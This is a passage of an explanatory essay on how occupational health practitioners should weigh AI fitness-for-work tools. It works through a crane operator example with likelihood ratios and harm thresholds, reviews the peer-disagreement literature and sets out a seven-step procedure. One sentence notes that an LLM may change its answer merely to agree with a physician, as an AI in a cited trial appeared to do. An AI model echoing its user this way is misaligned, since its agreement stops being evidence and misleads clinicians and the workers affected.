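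Services can reduce the pressure to agree with a tool without waiting for the law. They can support a practitioner who overrode the tool for a good reason, even if the tool turns out to have been right, and take it just as seriously when someone accepts wrong advice without checking it.

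## How should a practitioner decide whether to follow or override?

A practitioner has good reason to override a tool's prediction if the tool used wrong information, or if they know something the tool did not use that changes the risk enough to change the decision. They can also accept the prediction but reject the recommendation, because a probability does not determine how much risk is acceptable or how the job could be changed. Researchers have tested parts of this approach, mostly outside occupational health, but not the whole approach.

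### What a risk score does not settle

In *Occupational Physicians Should Not Rely Solely on Artificial Intelligence in Fitness-for-Work Decisions*, Rusli (2026) imagines a crane operator who arrives for a routine shift and learns that an AI system has classified him as unfit for work. The system has combined his recent medical notes, fatigue indicators, sleep data from a wearable device and a pattern of short absences. Rusli, a specialist in occupational medicine, argues that the question is whether this worker can safely do this work, in this workplace, at this time.

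Suppose the system correctly estimates a 30% risk (an invented figure) that he has a sleep disorder that makes him dangerously drowsy at work. The physician still has to find out whether he lifts loads over a busy street or an empty yard. He might be able to work only day shifts, or work on the ground until a hospital has tested him. Rusli adds that important information may be missing or hard to quantify, such as a recent improvement in symptoms or a supportive supervisor.

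The data may also be a poor substitute for what the physician wants to know. Rusli cites a widely used health algorithm that was racially biased because it predicted the cost of people's care instead of how ill they were. Some groups had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally ill people in other groups. Short absences could be a similarly poor measure of fatigue if the operator took them to drive his mother to dialysis.

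He can only point this out if someone tells him which data the tool used. Rusli therefore wants workers to receive an explanation they can understand, including the tool's part in the decision. They should also be able to correct wrong data, ask for a review and seek a second opinion.

Six Dijkstra, Siebrand and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Considerations of Using Machine Learning for Decision Support in Occupational Health*, discuss another invented but less dramatic case. Tom is 54 and leads a team at a car plant. He feels tired and has gained weight, so he sees an occupational health professional, whose tool recommends physical training, a change of diet and a mental health intervention. The professional agrees with the first two but would have replaced the third with something else. Tom says he is not mentally ill, just tired of a recent reorganisation, and he fears that a mental health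 problem could cost him his job. The professional wonders whether to persuade him, but would first have to be convinced that the advice is correct.

The professional can follow the advice on exercise and diet without following the rest. Tom's remark about the reorganisation may be information the tool lacked, but his fear for his job also gives him a reason to play down his symptoms. The professional could ask whether the tiredness began before the reorganisation and explain that employers do not usually see individual results from such assessments.

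Tom is also free to refuse good advice, since the consequences fall mainly on him. The crane operator should be able to correct the facts and challenge the reasoning, but he cannot accept the risk on behalf of the colleagues who work under the load.

### How consistent is professional judgement?

Rusli accepts that human judgement is imperfect, that occupational physicians often work under time pressure, and that no single validated method gives clear answers for every job. Rusli sees these as reasons to use AI as an aid, but not to let it decide alone. That seems right, but it leaves open how much weight the physician should give the tool.

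The essay gives no figures for how often occupational physicians disagree with one another or with their own earlier decisions. Goldberg's experiment with formulas that copied clinicians' habits suggests that such inconsistency could make their judgements less accurate.

A physician can also be inconsistent about how much risk to accept. On Monday she might let an operator with an 8% risk keep working, and on Friday, after reading about a crane accident, restrict one with a 6% risk. This can happen even if she assesses both men as individuals and visits both sites, as Rusli would want. Taking more circumstances into account can make her less consistent, because it gives her more possible reasons for either decision.

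A service can limit both kinds of inconsistency without handing the decision to a tool. If the tool is well validated, the physician can start from its estimate and change it only for facts she can name. The service can agree in advance how much risk is acceptable for each type of job, so that the limit does not depend on who is on duty. The physician would still need judgement to find the facts, talk to the worker and design adjustments.

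### A worked case

All the numbers in this case are invented. A tool flags a crane operator as likely to have a sleep disorder that makes him dangerously drowsy. The disorder affects 5% of crane operators, and the tool has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. As in the woodworker example, it flags 135 of every 1,000 operators, and 40 of them have the disorder, so the chance that this operator has it is about 30%.

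The physician then learns that he recently had a normal result on a hospital test of how well he can stay awake. The tool did not have this result. The likelihood ratio shows how much it should change the estimate. This is the share of people with the disorder who have a normal result, divided by the share of people without the disorder who do. Among flagged operators, suppose the figures are as follows:

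| | Has the disorder | Does not have it | Share with the disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flagged operators | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Flagged operators with a normal test | 6 | 71 | 7.8% |

A normal result occurs in 15% of those with the disorder and 75% of those without it, so the likelihood ratio is 0.2. The physician can get the same answer without the second row of the table:

odds before the test result = 40/95 = 0.42

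odds after the test result = 0.42 × 0.2 = 0.084, a probability of 7.8%

Whether 7.8% is low enough depends on the harm each mistake would do. Suppose the service considers it nine times as bad to miss a case as to restrict an operator who does not have the disorder. If ten operators each have a 10% risk, clearing them all means one missed case on average, and restricting them all means nine wrongful restrictions. These are equally bad, so the threshold is 10%:

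threshold = 1 / (1 + harm of a missed case relative to a wrongful restriction) = 1 / (1 + 9) = 10%

The operator's risk is below the threshold, so the physician is justified in overriding the flag. If the likelihood ratio were 0.3, the risk would be 11.2% and she should not override it. In the table, that ratio would mean 9 operators with the disorder had a normal test instead of 6. Few services could estimate the ratio that precisely, so when the risk is close to the threshold, a further test is usually better than confidently following or overriding the flag.

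The harm ratio is also uncertain. At a risk of 7.8%, the override is justified as long as a missed case is less than about 12 times as bad as a wrongful restriction. A service can check whether its ratio is plausible by comparing the threshold it implies with the base rate. A ratio above 19 gives a threshold below 5%, which would mean restricting an average operator before anyone had assessed him. If the service would never do that, its real ratio is no higher than 19.

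Adjustments can change the answer too. Suppose the operator lifted loads only over a closed yard, and this halved the harm of missing the disorder. The harm ratio would fall to 4.5 and the threshold would rise to 18%. He could then keep working the crane under that condition, because his risk of 11.2% would be below the threshold.

The same method works when the tool has not flagged an operator. Only 10 of the 865 unflagged operators have the disorder, so the physician would need a fact with a likelihood ratio of at least 9.5 to raise the risk to 10%. A colleague's report that the operator fell asleep at the controls last week might be enough, but a complaint of occasional tiredness probably would not.

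The physician must not apply this calculation to a fact the tool has already used, or she will count it twice, as the radiologist did with the faint shadow. She should also use a ratio measured in flagged workers, because the same test may be more or less informative among them than among operators in general.

With an LLM, it is hard to know which facts influenced the answer. A hospital letter may have been in the file without affecting the output. The physician could run the case several times with and without the letter, but answers can vary between runs anyway, so the physician could learn little from a small difference.

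### Checking whether overrides help

A service can also check whether its practitioners' overrides improve decisions overall. For yes-or-no decisions where both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the rule is:

new accuracy = tool accuracy + override rate × (2 × share of overrides that are right − 1)

Overrides improve accuracy if more than half of them are right, because each one either corrects a wrong recommendation or replaces a correct one with a mistake. Suppose a tool is right in 80% of cases and practitioners override it in 15%. If 40% of the overrides are right, they correct the tool in 6% of all cases and introduce mistakes in 9%, so accuracy falls to 77%. If 70% are right, accuracy rises to 86%.

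The rule also limits how many overrides can be useful. If a tool is wrong in 5% of cases and practitioners override it in 15%, at most a third of the overrides can be right, and accuracy cannot exceed 90%. Overriding any tool more than twice as often as it is wrong must lower accuracy.

But accuracy is a poor measure when one mistake is much worse than the other. In the crane example, the tool classifies 895 of 1,000 operators correctly. A physician who overrode every flag would be right in 95 of 135 overrides, or 70%, and would raise accuracy to 95%, but she would miss all 50 operators with the disorder. If a wrongful restriction counts as one unit of harm and a missed case as nine, following the tool causes 185 units of harm and overriding every flag causes 450.

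The service should therefore count overrides of flags separately from cases where a practitioner restricted someone the tool had not flagged. With the 10% threshold, overriding flags helps on average only if more than 90% of those overrides are right, while restricting unflagged operators helps if more than 10% of those restricted have the disorder.

To do this, the service has to learn the outcome of every override, not just those that led to an accident. A sleep clinic can usually establish whether an operator has the disorder, but for many other "unfit" decisions the outcome will stay unknown. Small numbers also make the estimate imprecise. If practitioners override 60 of 400 recommendations and 42 of those overrides are right, the true share of correct overrides could plausibly be from 58% to 82%.

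### Is a tool like a colleague who disagrees?

Philosophers use the term peer disagreement for a dispute between two people who are equally competent to judge a question. According to the equal weight view, learning that a peer disagrees should make you less confident, because their opinion deserves as much weight as yours. According to the steadfast view, you may reasonably keep your own opinion.

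Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens applied this debate to medicine in 2020, using the example of a dermatologist and an algorithm that reach different diagnoses of a skin disease with similar confidence. They wrote that deferring to an algorithm trained on several experts' opinions "would seem like a reasonable choice". Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, treat them as defenders of deference because of this remark, but they were more hesitant. They had novices particularly in mind, and they thought that a clinician who cannot assess an opaque algorithm lacks proper grounds for deferring to it. *The Deception of Certainty* discusses the especially difficult case in which a tool contradicts established methods and nobody can check its answer, but it leaves open how often this happens.

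Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, argue that a diagnostic AI is not a peer. Two physicians who disagree can exchange reasons until one persuades the other or they decide to collect more evidence. An AI of the kind they discuss cannot explain its diagnosis or respond to a physician's reasons, yet the physician has to justify departing from its answer.

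Kempt and Nagel support this with an analogy in which a physician asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion, and the colleague disagrees but dies before the two can discuss it. In their view, the physician may not simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it.

This argument is convincing about responsibility but less convincing about evidence. A careful physician would surely examine the patient again after reading the colleague's note, and would take the note more seriously if the colleague had usually been right. Kempt and Nagel say a track record is a general argument and does not apply to a specific disagreement. But the death rate in Grove and Meehl's example of a risky operation is just as general, and the patient is right to ask for it. The tool's record in cases where a competent physician disagreed with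 it would be even more relevant.

So a practitioner does not need to decide whether a tool is a peer. In the crane example, the physician treated the flag as evidence and used its error rates to decide how much it should count. One method in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* treats the tool more like a peer by, in effect, averaging its probabilities with the clinician's. This would give the wrong answer for the crane operator, because the physician's 7.8% already takes the flag into account. Averaging it with the tool's 30% gives 19%, which is above the threshold.

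Kempt and Nagel published their argument before practitioners could debate a case with ChatGPT. An LLM does offer reasons, and it may change its answer when a physician objects. But that change is weak evidence that the objection is right if the LLM tends to repeat what physicians tell it, as the AI in the trial by Everett and colleagues appeared to do.

### Does every disagreement need a second opinion?

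Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement", under which a physician must consult another physician if the AI's diagnosis contradicts their own, but needs to take no further step if it agrees.

Consulting a second physician about every disagreement with the tool would be expensive in occupational health. The Dutch insurance physicians initially disagreed with their model in more than half of their judgements.

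The rule of disagreement also does nothing about mistakes the physician and the tool share. Jongsma and Sand, in *Agree to disagree*, reply that the burden of proof should be the same whether the two agree or disagree. In the invented example of 100 claimants above, the tool and the physician disagreed about 35 and were both wrong about 15. Under the rule, another physician would review the 35 but none of the 15. Pozzi and colleagues point out that such "false confirmation" can make a physician surer of a wrong answer. A service could reduce this risk by also sending a random sample of agreements for review.

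Pozzi and colleagues criticise all the general rules, including the idea that humans should simply overrule the machine. They cite a 2015 accident at Alton Towers, a British theme park, where five people were seriously injured after a person overrode a rollercoaster's computerised safety system.

Their main example is a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An imaginary AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The physician has seen that the patient is stable and worried about bleeding, and prefers close monitoring. Finding a second physician could cause a dangerous delay, and that physician might recommend a third treatment. Delay is usually less of a problem in occupational health, because a worker can often do other duties for a few days.

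Their more useful point is that disagreements have different sources, which need different responses. If the physician has evidence the tool lacks, such as the crane operator's test result, she should update the estimate. If she and the tool use the same evidence but weight it differently, she needs data on how strongly it predicts the disorder. If the disagreement is over how much risk is acceptable, a more accurate prediction will not help, and the service has to decide how much to accept.

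Pozzi and colleagues suggest that the physician in their example might compromise on a short course of blood thinners. That may be sensible for a drug, but a compromise is not always better than both options. Letting the crane operator work half his usual hours would carry roughly half the danger of clearing him and half the lost crane work of restricting him. The expected harm would fall between those of the two options, so it would be no lower than that of the better one.

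It would also be wrong to make the worker choose between the physician and the tool. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that patients cannot reasonably choose between rival authorities if they cannot assess either. The crane operator can explain his absences and say which adjustments would suit him, but the physician has to assess the statistics.

### A procedure

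Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol could suit every disagreement. That is a good argument against a rule that dictates the answer, but a fixed order of questions can still lead to different answers in different cases. It may also make practitioners more consistent. The order below is for decisions with serious consequences, such as fitness for work. For a routine hearing alert, the second and third steps are usually enough.

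Ideally, the practitioner records a forecast before seeing the tool's output. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) warn that a physician who sees the machine's diagnosis first could reason backwards to a diagnosis that fits it. Experiments in which people decide before seeing the advice have had mixed results.

1. Check the validation. The service should do this once for each version of a tool and tell practitioners which workers and decisions the results cover. For anyone else, the output is a reason to look further, not a reliable probability. Qazi and colleagues' second trial tested part of this step, but it showed physicians the tool's accuracy only in combination with traffic lights.

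2. Look for missing or wrong inputs. The practitioner goes through the main ones with the worker, such as the job, shifts, medication and dates of tests. If the tool has the wrong job title, they should correct it and run the tool again before considering an override. The experiments described earlier did not test this step separately.

3. Name any new facts. For each one, the practitioner asks whether the tool already used it and roughly how much it should change the risk. A broken-leg case is the extreme, where one fact settles the matter. If there is nothing to name, the tool's estimate should usually stand. The evidence for this step is indirect. Radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment did better with contextual information that the AI lacked, but nobody asked them to estimate likelihood ratios.

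4. Consider the stakes. The practitioner compares the risk with the limit for that type of job, then checks whether an adjustment would make a higher risk acceptable. The threshold formula follows from the assumptions about harm, but whether practitioners make better fitness decisions with it is untested.

5. Get a second opinion if the risk is close to the limit, or if the practitioner and the tool are far apart and no fact explains why. The colleague should judge the case before seeing either answer. The Swedish breast-screening trial tested second readings triggered by a high risk score, but not by disagreement.

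6. Record the decision and the reasons for it, whether or not the practitioner followed the tool. Mock jurors gave radiologists credit for a more careful procedure, but none of those experiments tested whether keeping such a record makes decisions more accurate.

7. Follow up. The practitioner finds out what happened, and the service adds the case to its audit. Feedback has good theoretical support, but Jackson and colleagues found no study that told clinicians how well they were using a tool's advice.

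Practitioners would probably need to practise these steps. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a systematic review, includes the suggestion that physicians train in managing disagreements with AI. A service could start with past cases whose outcomes are known.

### What to record

Rusli recommends recording how the physician used the AI, which data it relied on, its known limitations, whether the worker could correct the information, which adjustments the physician considered and why they reached the final decision. Adding the practitioner's own forecast and a date for follow-up makes the record useful for an audit. For the crane operator, it might look like this:

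| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Physician's forecast before seeing the tool's output | Disorder unlikely, about 10% |
| Tool and output | Fatigue tool, version 3.2: flagged, about 30% of flags correct |
| Data used and known limits | Medical notes, sleep data, absences; no hospital sleep tests |
| Worker's comments and corrections | Short absences were for his mother's dialysis; not used to change the estimate |
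| New fact and source | Normal wakefulness test last month, hospital letter seen |
| Adjustments considered | Closed yard only; not needed at this level of risk |
| Decision and reason | Flag overridden, fit for crane work; estimated risk 7.8%, agreed limit 10% |
| Follow-up | Review symptoms and arrange a sleep study within three months |

The manager should not receive this record. As Rusli says, the employer needs to know the worker's capacity, restrictions and adjustments, not unnecessary details of a diagnosis. A report that he is fit for crane work and due for review in three months would be enough.

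Practitioners should write an equally long record whether they follow the tool or override it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a doctor who judges a thyroid lump to be a harmless cyst when an AI tool has flagged it as probably cancerous. To override the tool, the doctor has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy. If the software requires reasons only for an override, a tired practitioner can save time by agreeing. The service would also have no record of why practitioners followed advice that turned out to be wrong.
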